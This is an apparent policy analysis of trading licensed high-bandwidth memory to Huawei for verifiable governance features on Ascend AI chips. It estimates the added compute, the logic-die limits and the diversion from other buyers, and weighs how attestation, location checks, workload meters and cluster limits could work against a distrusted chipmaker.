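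CXMT's yield in the second quarter of 2027 will be the first good test of how long the shortage will last. Morgan Stanley expects the yield to reach 50 to 70 percent by then. If it is still near 25 percent, Washington probably has until 2030 to make a deal. If it is near 70 percent and the Shanghai plant is running, a deal that took a year to negotiate would be finished only a few months before the memory lost most of its value to Beijing.

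## What foreign memory would add to Chinese compute output

By 2029, China may produce enough memory itself to remove most of the value of an American offer. Until then, the offer's effect on China's computing power depends on how many chips Huawei could finish with each shipment and how fast those chips would be. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by calculating how many chips the available memory would allow, then how much compute those chips would provide. The same method works for an import quota.

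### From memory stacks to H100-equivalents

The model matches the memory Huawei can get from each source to a chip that can use it. It then divides the number of memory stacks by the number in each chip to get the number of packages Huawei can start assembling. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of these packages work, and multiplies the number of working chips by their speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

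The comparison for the Ascend 950 uses one-byte numbers. The chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on them and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.505 H100-equivalents. The older 910C does not handle one-byte numbers natively, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on two-byte numbers. Epoch AI's published total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 H100-equivalents, more than the newer 950.

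| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR (no HBM) | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | About 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of that computing power, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average six to seven times as fast.

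With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 240,000 chips in 2026, or 121,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half a percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI thinks this could grow to around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. By then Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million a year, so Huawei's output would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

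That 1 percent figure leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR. In 2026 the 950PR provides about three times as much compute as all the chips with Chinese HBM, so the figure understates what Huawei can make without imports. But the model assumes memory will remain the main limit through 2028. If Huawei ran short of logic dies or packaging capacity first, its output would be lower.

Memory also accounts for less of the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's compute output each year. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage in compute per gigabyte to rise to 9 times. A gigabyte of licensed memory would therefore help Huawei catch up less in 2028 than in 2026.

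### Other forecasts for 2026 and 2027

McGuire's forecast of 2 million Ascends in 2026, worth 4 percent of Nvidia's compute, was his high case. In that case, Huawei's compute fell to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. His median case had half as many chips, with 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, worth under 3 percent and then 1 percent of Nvidia's compute. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is midway between his two forecasts for 2026.

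This agreement is weaker support than it looks. McGuire based his median case on the high end of public estimates and assumed further growth, without working out how much memory Huawei would have. The shares also depend on Nvidia's output, which he assumed would be 6.75 million chips in 2026, compared with Epoch AI's 5.9 million. Still, according to both forecasts, Huawei's share is small, and plausible errors in the number of Ascends would not change this.

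Huawei's expected revenue is another rough check on the estimate of 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which would be $8,000 per chip, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI guesses for a 950DT. The 950PR is presumably much cheaper because it uses cheaper memory, but 1.5 million still seems more likely to be too high than too low.

### Ten times the domestic supply

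Epoch AI also calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to roughly 11 million, or about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The calculation also applies to licensed memory, because a stack can be used to make the same chip whether or not it was sold legally. If anything, licensed stacks would be more useful, because they would arrive undamaged and on a schedule, which would let Huawei design chips around them.

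But no realistic license would cover that much memory. Epoch AI calls the flow implausibly large and prices it at over $40 billion, at $15 per GB, which implies about 2.7 billion GB. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed an estimate that total DRAM production would be about 40 billion GB worldwide in 2026. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (TrendForce, 2026) put HBM's share at about 9 percent, or 3.6 billion GB. Huawei would therefore need about three-quarters of the world's estimated 2026 HBM output, and enough logic dies to use it. The 11 percent is best read as a ceiling on what foreign memory could do for Huawei by 2028.

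### A small, a medium and a large quota

A realistic quota is easier to assess with the model's own formula:

H100-equivalents = stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield × H100-equivalents per chip

If the United States licensed 1 million 24 GB stacks of high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could assemble 250,000 Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each, and 200,000 of them would work. Each working chip is equivalent to 0.505 H100s, so together they would add about 101,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one for every ten stacks.

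| Quota | Stacks per year | Working 950DTs | H100-equivalents | As a share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500,000 | 100,000 | 51,000 | 0.2% |
| Medium | 5 million | 1 million | 505,000 | 2.2% |
| Large | 20 million | 4 million | 2.0 million | 8.8% |

The small quota would raise Huawei's 2026 output by about 6 percent, and the medium one by 57 percent. The large quota would more than triple it, but would require more stacks every year than China stockpiled before the 2024 controls.

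The small quota might add even less than the table shows. In Epoch AI's scenario for smuggling in 2026, Huawei gets 400,000 stacks, enough for 80,000 working 950DTs. If Huawei stopped buying smuggled memory once it could buy legally at a lower price, a quota of 500,000 stacks would add only about 20,000 chips. Washington would then get a governance feature on chips that Huawei would mostly have built anyway. If Huawei kept buying smuggled memory too, the full 100,000 chips would be additional.

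These results depend on the packaging yield and the type of memory licensed. At the 70 percent yield that AI Frontiers uses, a million stacks would make about 88,000 H100-equivalents. If the license covered only HBM2E, Huawei would have to put eight 16 GB stacks in each 910C, and a million stacks would make 100,000 chips, or about 79,000 H100-equivalents. Restricting the offer to this older memory would reduce the compute Huawei gets from each stack by only about a fifth.

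The effect of a quota would also depend on whether Washington counted it in stacks or gigabytes. The larger version of the 950DT has four 36 GB stacks, so under a quota counted in stacks, Huawei could import 50 percent more memory than for the smaller version and make just as many chips. A quota of 24 million GB would be enough for 200,000 of the smaller version or 133,000 of the larger one.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its flagship chip with the Ascend 960, due in late 2027. If the 960 used eight memory stacks of the same size, each stack would still support a tenth of an H100-equivalent. If it used four taller stacks, each would support a fifth, and a quota set in 2026 and counted in stacks would allow twice the compute intended.

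All of these figures compare chips by their specifications. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire, while its specifications suggest 79 percent. If the 950DT fell short by the same proportion, a million stacks would add the equivalent of about 77,000 H100s in practice. Huawei's software is improving, though, so this gap may shrink.

### The supply of logic dies

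Each 950DT needs two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters. A failed package wastes its dies along with its memory, so every two licensed stacks require one good die, regardless of the packaging yield.

A standard approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*), where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of a die. The second term subtracts the partial dies at the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a 400-square-millimeter die, this gives about 143 candidate dies.

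Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows how many of those work. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size with a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip that yields 70 percent. If defects fall at random, the same defect density implies a yield of about 35 percent for a 400-square-millimeter die. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relayed a forecast that SMIC's AI chips would yield 30 percent by the end of 2025. The 950's die is smaller than those, so its equivalent yield would be nearly 50 percent. However, the 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart an N+3 phone chip and found that SMIC gets its density by printing some layers in many more steps, which raises costs and makes errors more likely. A yield of 35 percent, or about 50 good dies per wafer, therefore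 seems the safer assumption.

| Quota | Good dies needed per year | Wafers per month at 35% yield | Wafers per month at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250,000 | 420 | 290 |
| Medium | 2.5 million | 4,200 | 2,900 |
| Large | 10 million | 16,700 | 11,700 |

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed a Nikkei report in February that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and hoped to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Morgan Stanley forecast only 7,000 wafers a month for 2025, mostly for Ascend chips.

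*华为43%，寒武11%*, a column on the Chinese site TMTPost, gives a target of 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but it is a weak source. It gives Huawei 43 percent of that capacity but also 15,000 wafers, which would be only 21 percent. It also says the capacity would make 2.6 million AI chips a year, which is about three per wafer, compared with 20 under the assumptions used here.

The next table shows how large a quota could be before Huawei ran out of logic dies. It assumes a 35 percent yield and sets aside enough dies for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

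| Wafers per month for Ascend 950 dies | Basis | Largest quota Huawei could use | Added H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025 | 3 million stacks | 310,000 |
| 10,000 | Half of Nikkei's upper figure for China | 6.7 million stacks | 670,000 |
| 20,000 | The most that Patel and colleagues' baseline gives to Ascend | 19 million stacks | 1.9 million |

Huawei could use all of the small quota under any of these estimates. It could use all of the medium one unless SMIC's capacity for Ascend is near Morgan Stanley's figure. The large quota would exceed the logic limit in all three rows, though only slightly in the last.

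SMIC has little idle capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter and that it was raising prices. That figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older kinds of chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 companies competing for its advanced lines, and call those lines a more immediate constraint on China than chip design. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because they were comparing manufacturing with design rather than with memory. Extra wafers for Huawei would therefore probably come at the expense of other customers, such as Cambricon, and their lost output would offset some of the compute that licensed memory added at Huawei.

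China has several ways to increase its supply of logic for AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, since Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still get theirs from TSMC. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026, and that three new plants for Huawei's chips could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+3 and its predecessor to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, on government orders. If these plans go well, China could have enough logic for even the large quota by 2028.

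Logic production would become the limit sooner with the older memory. A 910C die is so large that only about 80 fit on a wafer, and about 14 of those would work at the phone chip's defect density. Using a million HBM2E stacks in 910Cs would take around 17,600 wafers, compared with 10,000 for a million stacks in 950DTs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies for the 910C to run out by mid-2026.

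Huawei would need far more memory and wafer capacity to make the more than 5 million 910Cs forecast for 2026 with unlimited memory. Those chips would need about 50 million stacks, more than a fifth of the world's HBM. At Morgan Stanley's 30 percent yield, they would also take roughly 43,000 wafers a month, most of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have for all its advanced customers.

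### Output measured by memory bandwidth

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode. The 950DT has 4 TB/s of bandwidth and the H100 has 3.35 TB/s, so each 950DT counts as 1.19 H100s by bandwidth but only 0.505 by arithmetic. A million licensed stacks would add about 239,000 H100s' worth of bandwidth.

Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM will provide 1.4 percent of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Adding the 950PRs, the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory brings Huawei's 2026 total to the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's. The medium quota would add the bandwidth of another 1.19 million H100s, which would double Huawei's total bandwidth and increase its total arithmetic output by 57 percent.

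The difference between counting arithmetic and counting bandwidth would be largest if Huawei ran short of logic dies. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic, so Huawei could use licensed HBM in chips that would otherwise have had slower memory. Converting all 750,000 of the 950PRs planned for 2026 into 950DTs would take 3.75 million stacks. An American official who counted only arithmetic would find no added H100-equivalents, but each chip would gain 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, for a total equal to the bandwidth of more than 500,000 H100s.

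For this reason, licensed memory would probably help Chinese companies more with serving models than with the most arithmetic-heavy kinds of training. It would also help with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes many answers and learns from their scores, because writing the answers is decode. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory partly for this reason. At Epoch AI's rough prices, the 950DT even matches Nvidia's B300 at about 0.2 GB per second of bandwidth per dollar, though Nvidia's better software would still give its customers more from the same hardware.

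A limit on which generation of memory could be supplied would reduce this benefit somewhat. Four ordinary HBM3 stacks provide about 3.3 TB/s, so a 950DT would need the faster HBM3E to reach its full 4 TB/s, though its arithmetic speed would be the same with either.

### Whether American buyers would go short

The unnamed official's warning that sales to China would take HBM from American buyers is largely right, at least through 2027, because an American license would add a buyer but no memory to a market already short of supply. Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and that customers keep asking for more. SK Hynix has requests for more than twice the HBM it can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026).

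How much American companies would lose depends on the size of the quota. The 3.6 billion GB estimate of world supply seems about right, because it agrees with a separate figure for Samsung. GMT8Press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026 are expected to exceed 100 billion* (2026) says in its text that Samsung will ship over 10 billion gigabits, which is 1.25 billion GB, or about 35 percent of that supply. Samsung's share of HBM revenue is 33 percent. (The headline's figure is ten times higher and would exceed the whole world's supply.)

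| Quota | HBM used (million GB) | Share of 2026 world supply | Nvidia output lost if Nvidia gave up all the memory (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 0.3% | 140,000 |
| Medium | 120 | 3.3% | 1.4 million |
| Large | 480 | 13% | 5.5 million |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte. Under the medium quota, Huawei would gain about 505,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia could lose nearly 6 percent of its 2026 output. By 2028, when the ratio reaches 9, Nvidia would lose nine H100-equivalents for each one Huawei gained from the same trade. The diversion argument is therefore stronger than it looks from the small shares of world supply.

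Nvidia probably wouldn't bear the whole loss, however. It uses about half of the world's HBM, and large buyers have protected themselves with contracts. SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Huawei would compete for the rest, so companies without such contracts, some of them not American, are the most likely to lose memory.

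Memory makers could also make more HBM by using wafers now used for ordinary DRAM. TrendForce calculated that HBM had become less profitable than a common kind of server memory by early 2026, and expects suppliers to divide their wafers according to the prices they can get. A Chinese buyer willing to pay well could therefore draw capacity away from server, phone and computer memory rather than from Nvidia. TrendForce's estimates imply that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so supplying the medium quota this way would reduce the world's DRAM output by about 1 percent. Shifting production would take time, since suppliers would also need more stacking equipment.

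Supply is growing fast enough to replace a modest quota fairly quickly. I-Connect007's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* cited a TrendForce forecast that HBM consumption would rise 70 percent in 2026, or about 1.5 billion GB. At that rate, the medium quota would use up about one month's growth and the large quota about four months'. TrendForce's later estimates of HBM's share of DRAM suggest slower growth, so replacing the quota could take somewhat longer.

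Licensing only HBM3 would not divert the newer stacks that Nvidia uses, but making HBM3 would still take up DRAM wafers and stacking equipment unless the memory makers had old stock to sell.

Washington has already accepted diversion on a similar scale. The 750,000 H200s it cleared Chinese companies to buy would contain about 106 million GB of HBM, nearly as much as the medium quota, and would give China about 1.7 times as much compute as Huawei could produce with the same amount of memory. A critic who opposes the exchange only because it diverts HBM from American buyers should therefore object at least as strongly to the H200 sales, although the sales bring revenue to Nvidia instead of helping Huawei.

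## Whether Ascend chips could carry features that outsiders trust

A signed statement from an Ascend chip would be only as trustworthy as the hardware and firmware behind it, and both would come from Huawei, the company Washington wants to check.

### How attestation works

Attestation begins in the factory, where the maker gives each chip a secret key. The maker usually stores the key in eFuses, tiny links in the silicon that can't be reset once they are set. The chip can sign messages with the key but has no command for revealing it. The maker keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate that ties that key to the chip's serial number.

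Whenever the chip starts, it records which firmware it is running, a process called measured boot. A small program fixed in the silicon computes a hash of the first piece of firmware, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The first piece of firmware then does the same to the second, and so on. As Huawei's *Trusted Boot* explains for the company's Kunpeng server processors, protected registers collect the results. Each new measurement changes a register by this rule:

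new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of firmware)

Later software can add to this record but can't remove an earlier entry without restarting the machine.

Secure boot, a separate function, blocks firmware that the maker has not signed. Measured boot records which firmware ran, so outsiders can decide for themselves whether to accept it.

To check a chip, an outside verifier sends it a random number, called a challenge. The chip combines the challenge with its identity and the register's value, and signs the result. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can answer with an old report. The verifier confirms the signature with the chip's public key, checks that the register's value matches the one for approved firmware, and looks for the chip on a list of declared chips. If a chip doesn't answer, or answers from two data centers on the same day, inspectors have a reason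 to visit.

### When the chipmaker is under inspection

Attestation suits cloud computing, where customers trust the chipmaker and worry about whoever runs the data center. A hospital that rents an Nvidia GPU can check its firmware before sending patient records, and the data center can't fake the result because it doesn't have the chip's key. Under the exchange, Huawei would create the keys, write the firmware and design the circuits, so Washington would not have a chipmaker it trusts.

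If Huawei kept a copy of a chip's key, another computer could answer in the chip's place with a valid signature. Huawei could also certify chips that didn't exist, to account for memory that had gone into undeclared ones. Measured boot should expose unapproved firmware, but Huawei writes the program that takes the first measurement, and a rigged version could report the approved value whatever firmware was loaded. Measured boot would also miss any function that Huawei built into the circuits.

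Until outsiders have some control over the keys and the design, a valid signature shows only that Huawei vouches for a statement. That still has some value, because Beijing would find it hard to explain away a signed statement that inspectors later proved false. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) similarly argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering likely to be discovered, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible.

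### What Huawei documents today

Huawei (2025) describes most of the necessary parts in a white paper on the security of its computing products. Ascend chips have a hardware root of trust, the built-in keys and code that all later checks depend on. They support secure boot and DICE, a standard method of deriving a chip's keys from its secret and its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the keys. Huawei also lists remote attestation and a trusted execution environment, an isolated mode in which even the server's administrator can't read the model or the users' data. In this mode the chip generates a report of its identity and security status, which is close to what a verifier would need.

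As described, this resembles what Nvidia offers. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Nvidia's Hopper GPUs were the first with a trusted execution environment, and they can attest to their identity and firmware.

Huawei has commercial reasons to make these functions work. One of its products disguises a model's weights so that the model runs only on a particular Ascend chip, which slows the model by about 5 percent. Huawei sells this product as protection against theft, and the product depends on each chip having an identity that is hard to copy.

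Older Ascends may be able to attest without new hardware. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) added attestation to an early model, the Ascend 910A, by changing its firmware. Most of them worked at Huawei's research center in Zurich, so this is good evidence that a firmware update could be enough. But in their design the vendor installs the key and signs the firmware, and they assume the chip can be trusted. They also exclude side channels, which leak information through things like timing or power use. *GuardAIn*, apparently a later version of the design, requires no trust in the server around the chip. That helps a cloud customer more than an American inspector, who would mainly worry about Huawei.

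It is unclear which chips have the functions described in the white paper. Its section on Ascend names no models, so it doesn't establish that the 910C or the 950 can attest. According to a notice at the front, customers may not get every feature described. Huawei also doesn't disclose in the paper whether it keeps copies of chip keys.

Huawei gives more detail about its Kunpeng processors, whose startup code checks each stage of firmware using Huawei's own root public key. Huawei's *Hardware RoT* adds that eFuses in the processors hold this key and a secret root key. Ascend chips probably work in much the same way, which would mean that only Huawei could approve their firmware.

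Huawei reports that some of its boot and security firmware has passed Common Criteria evaluations at levels 4 and 5. In these evaluations, a laboratory tests a product against the maker's own claims, under assumptions the maker also wrote. For one security module, for example, Huawei added the assumption that the surrounding hardware would protect external storage. A pass is decent evidence that an ordinary attacker would struggle to change the firmware, but almost no evidence about what Huawei itself could do.

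### Four features in order of difficulty

Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms by readiness, from deployable now to speculative. Most of the ready ones are administrative, such as billing records from cloud companies, or rely on physical inspection. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters and off-switches inside the chip, are among the least mature.

The time estimates below also draw on Scher and Thiergart and on Avellar and Grunewald (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the paper by Avellar and Grunewald, considers only methods that could be ready in about a year. These estimates are not specific to Ascend chips, so applying them to Huawei is a judgment.

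| Feature | What it would show if it worked honestly | What Huawei would need | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | A declared chip exists and runs approved firmware | Firmware, if the chip has a suitable root of trust | About a year |
| Location | The chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Firmware, plus a network of servers | About a year |
| Workload size | How much computing the chip has done | Firmware for a weak version, new hardware for a strong one | 18 months to 4 years for new hardware |
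| Enforced limits | The chip cannot exceed an agreed limit | Outside network equipment, or new hardware | One to two years outside the chip, probably four or more inside it |

### Chip identity

An identity check would show that a declared chip exists, is switched on and holds its key, but not where the chip is or what it is computing.

Identity would be especially useful in this exchange because the memory would be sold by the stack. The HBM standard gives each stack a serial number that the attached processor can read. Firmware could include those numbers in the chip's signed report, and verifiers could compare them with sales records from Samsung and SK Hynix. Suppose Huawei bought a million stacks and put four in each 950DT, and one package in five failed. Working chips should report 800,000 serial numbers, and Huawei should hand over failed packages containing the other 200,000.

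This check is stronger than one based only on Huawei's list of chips, because the memory makers hold the other half of the records. But the numbers would still pass through Huawei's firmware, so inspectors would need to examine some stacks directly.

If the 950DT has the functions Huawei describes, most of the work would be agreeing on the report's format and giving verifiers the public keys. Ansari rates chip registries as a near-term technology.

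### Location

A verifier can estimate a chip's location by timing its answer to a challenge. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds over fiber comes from at most 1,000 kilometers away. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum in case the connection is faster than fiber, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometers. Congestion can make a chip look farther away than it is.

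The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly for its Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis therefore went too far in calling location tracking technically intractable. Its other complaint, that tracking is easy to bypass, is more reasonable, since Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined operator could mislead the system.

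Location checks would be less useful for Ascend chips than for Nvidia's. They can reveal that an Nvidia chip sold to Malaysia has probably moved to China, but Ascend chips are supposed to be in China. A verifier would want to know whether a chip is still in its declared building, and checks with a margin of error of hundreds of kilometers can't distinguish between two data centers in the same province. Greater precision would require many servers inside China, in places where Chinese authorities couldn't tamper with them.

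Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the chip's private key the main security problem, because anyone with the key could fake the chip's location. An Ascend chip's key would be at risk from the time the chip is manufactured. Visiting the building where the chips are supposed to be would be a better way to check their location.

### Workload size

A report of how much computing a chip has done would be more directly relevant to AI development. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An Ascend 950DT performs about 10^15 one-byte operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 289,000 chip-days, or 9,600 chips for 30 days.

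To rule out such a run, verifiers would need nearly complete reports. A feature that measured work accurately on most chips but missed a few would not be enough. A data center with 100,000 of these chips has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, so verifiers would have to account for more than 90 percent of them. If the developer could spread the run over a year, the share would rise to more than 99 percent.

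Ansari compares three designs for a meter. The cheapest would reuse the performance counters already in many chips. Nvidia's H100 counts operations and data traffic, and Huawei's firmware could probably report something similar. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a serious adversary.

James Petrie has proposed spreading up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks would be hard to remove but would have no protective casing.

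The third design, which Aarne and Petrie study, is a secure processor called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It handles all the data going in and out of the AI chip, from inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets if someone breaks in. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but one successful attack would defeat it. No published work yet establishes how much the processor would slow the AI chip down.

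Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, and then 4 more years before enough chips had them. The exchange could avoid most of those last 4 years because it would cover only new chips.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They think engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a device beside the chip doesn't require redesigning the chip. But FlexHEG's designers expected early versions to compromise on security, and thought strong physical protection could take several years.

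Huawei's Ascend 960 is due in late 2027, so its design is probably almost final. A meter inside the silicon would have to wait for the chip after the 960, but a separate processor on the circuit board might not.

### Enforced limits

Limits on cluster size could come sooner if equipment outside the chip imposed them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow connections to everything else. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but couldn't easily be used in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but wouldn't need to see any code.

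This could work because chips need to send out far less data to write text than to train a model with other groups of chips. If 128 chips wrote a million tokens per second at 4 bytes each, they would send out only 4 megabytes per second. Groups of chips training a model with 70 billion weights together would have to exchange updates of about 140 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. Over a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second, each exchange would take nearly four hours, and ordinary training needs many thousands of exchanges.

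Huawei's product line complicates the idea. If 950PRs handle prefill and 950DTs handle decode, the KV cache has to move between them, and it is far larger than the text. Both kinds of chip would therefore have to be in the same group, so the limit would cover 950PRs, which use no licensed memory. The limit would also conflict with Huawei's strategy of making up for weaker chips by linking more of them together.

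Training methods that need less communication are weakening these limits. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Limits inside the chip would take longer. In Petrie's design, each security block stops its part of the chip when a signed license runs out. Ansari thinks that such switches need more research and that many governments would refuse to let anyone else control them. Beijing, which alleged that Nvidia's H20 had a hidden shutdown function, would surely refuse.

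### Checking a chip made by a rival

Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security modules would be good enough for an agreement between rival states. Chip companies design them to resist less dangerous attackers, usually in a hurry, and buyers can't easily judge the result. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, or a new design that both sides develop together.

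If the two sides designed the features together, each would have to justify every choice to the other, which would make a deliberate weakness harder to hide. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency planted such a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. However, agreeing on a design would not prove that the factory followed it.

Open firmware would let outsiders compile the published code and compare its hash with the one in a chip's report. Aarne and Petrie think reviewers can check firmware and the logical design of a security processor fairly well after the fact, but physical defenses against tampering are much harder to verify. Publishing the firmware also wouldn't show whether the underlying circuits had correctly measured the firmware running on the chip.

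Inspectors could learn more by watching production. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing someone from each bloc at the plant and sending finished security processors to randomly chosen laboratories for testing. The most valuable step to watch would be the chip getting its key. If the chip generated the key internally and inspectors recorded the public half, Huawei would never need to handle the private half, though inspectors would still have to trust the circuit that generated the key.

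Beijing would be reluctant to let Americans into SMIC's most advanced plant. But a separate security processor is simple enough to make on an older production line, where China has less to protect.

Another option is to use two security processors, one from each side, and accept a report only if both agree. Neither government would then have to trust the other's processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. For a $20,000 950DT, that would mean an increase from $1,000 to $2,000. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the two answers, and Beijing would have to accept an American component beside every attested chip.

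Random tests could catch altered chips at an overseas packaging plant, and they would also work for chips packaged in China. Inspectors would need Huawei to share at least the design of the security functions to compare with the circuits. Even then, examining the circuits under a microscope wouldn't reveal whether Huawei had kept a copy of the key.

Sampling could continue once the chips were in use. Avellar and Grunewald propose telling owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, the owners of 100,000 Ascends would already replace about 450 a year, so inspectors could take another 100 without much disruption. Destroying those 100 in testing would cost about $2 million.

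Verifiers could build their own power meters, network monitors and cameras to watch the chips from outside, which would give them evidence that didn't pass through Huawei's hardware. According to Ansari, software trained on such signals and on chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. That would still mean about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs, and researchers have not systematically tested these methods against operators who try to disguise their work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether outside measurements could cover every chip without built-in security.

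Verifiers could also rerun parts of a declared training job and see whether they got the same results. They would need a computer cluster that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

### Combining attestation with visits

Attestation and physical inspection make up for some of each other's weaknesses. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that used nonworking replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. An inspector who challenged each chip electronically would have caught the replicas, because a dummy server has no key to sign with.

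The inspector's presence would also make copied keys less useful. If technicians disconnected the room from outside networks, any answer would have to come from inside it. The inspector could then give every chip a demanding calculation at the same moment and time the results. Someone who had copied 1,000 keys onto one computer could produce all 1,000 signatures, but wouldn't have enough computing power to finish 1,000 chips' calculations in time.

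This combination would confirm that the declared chips were present and working on the day of the visit, but it would not show what they did the week before. It requires less trust in Huawei than any remote report, and the calculation could run on chips already in production. But inspectors would need access to Chinese data centers, which Beijing might find harder to accept than the feature.

### What could be ready by the end of 2028

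Chip identity, backed by occasional visits, is the only one of the four features that looks both useful and achievable before around the end of 2028, when an offer of HBM3E or older memory loses most of its value. Location checks could be ready as early but would add little to a visit. An external limit on cluster size might also be ready, but it would require constant access to data centers and would make the machines much less useful to Huawei's customers.

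Even the identity feature leaves little time. If Huawei prepared the firmware while the two governments negotiated throughout 2027, the first attested chips could ship in early 2028. If Huawei waited for a signed agreement before starting a year of work, the memory would lose most of its value before the chips were ready.

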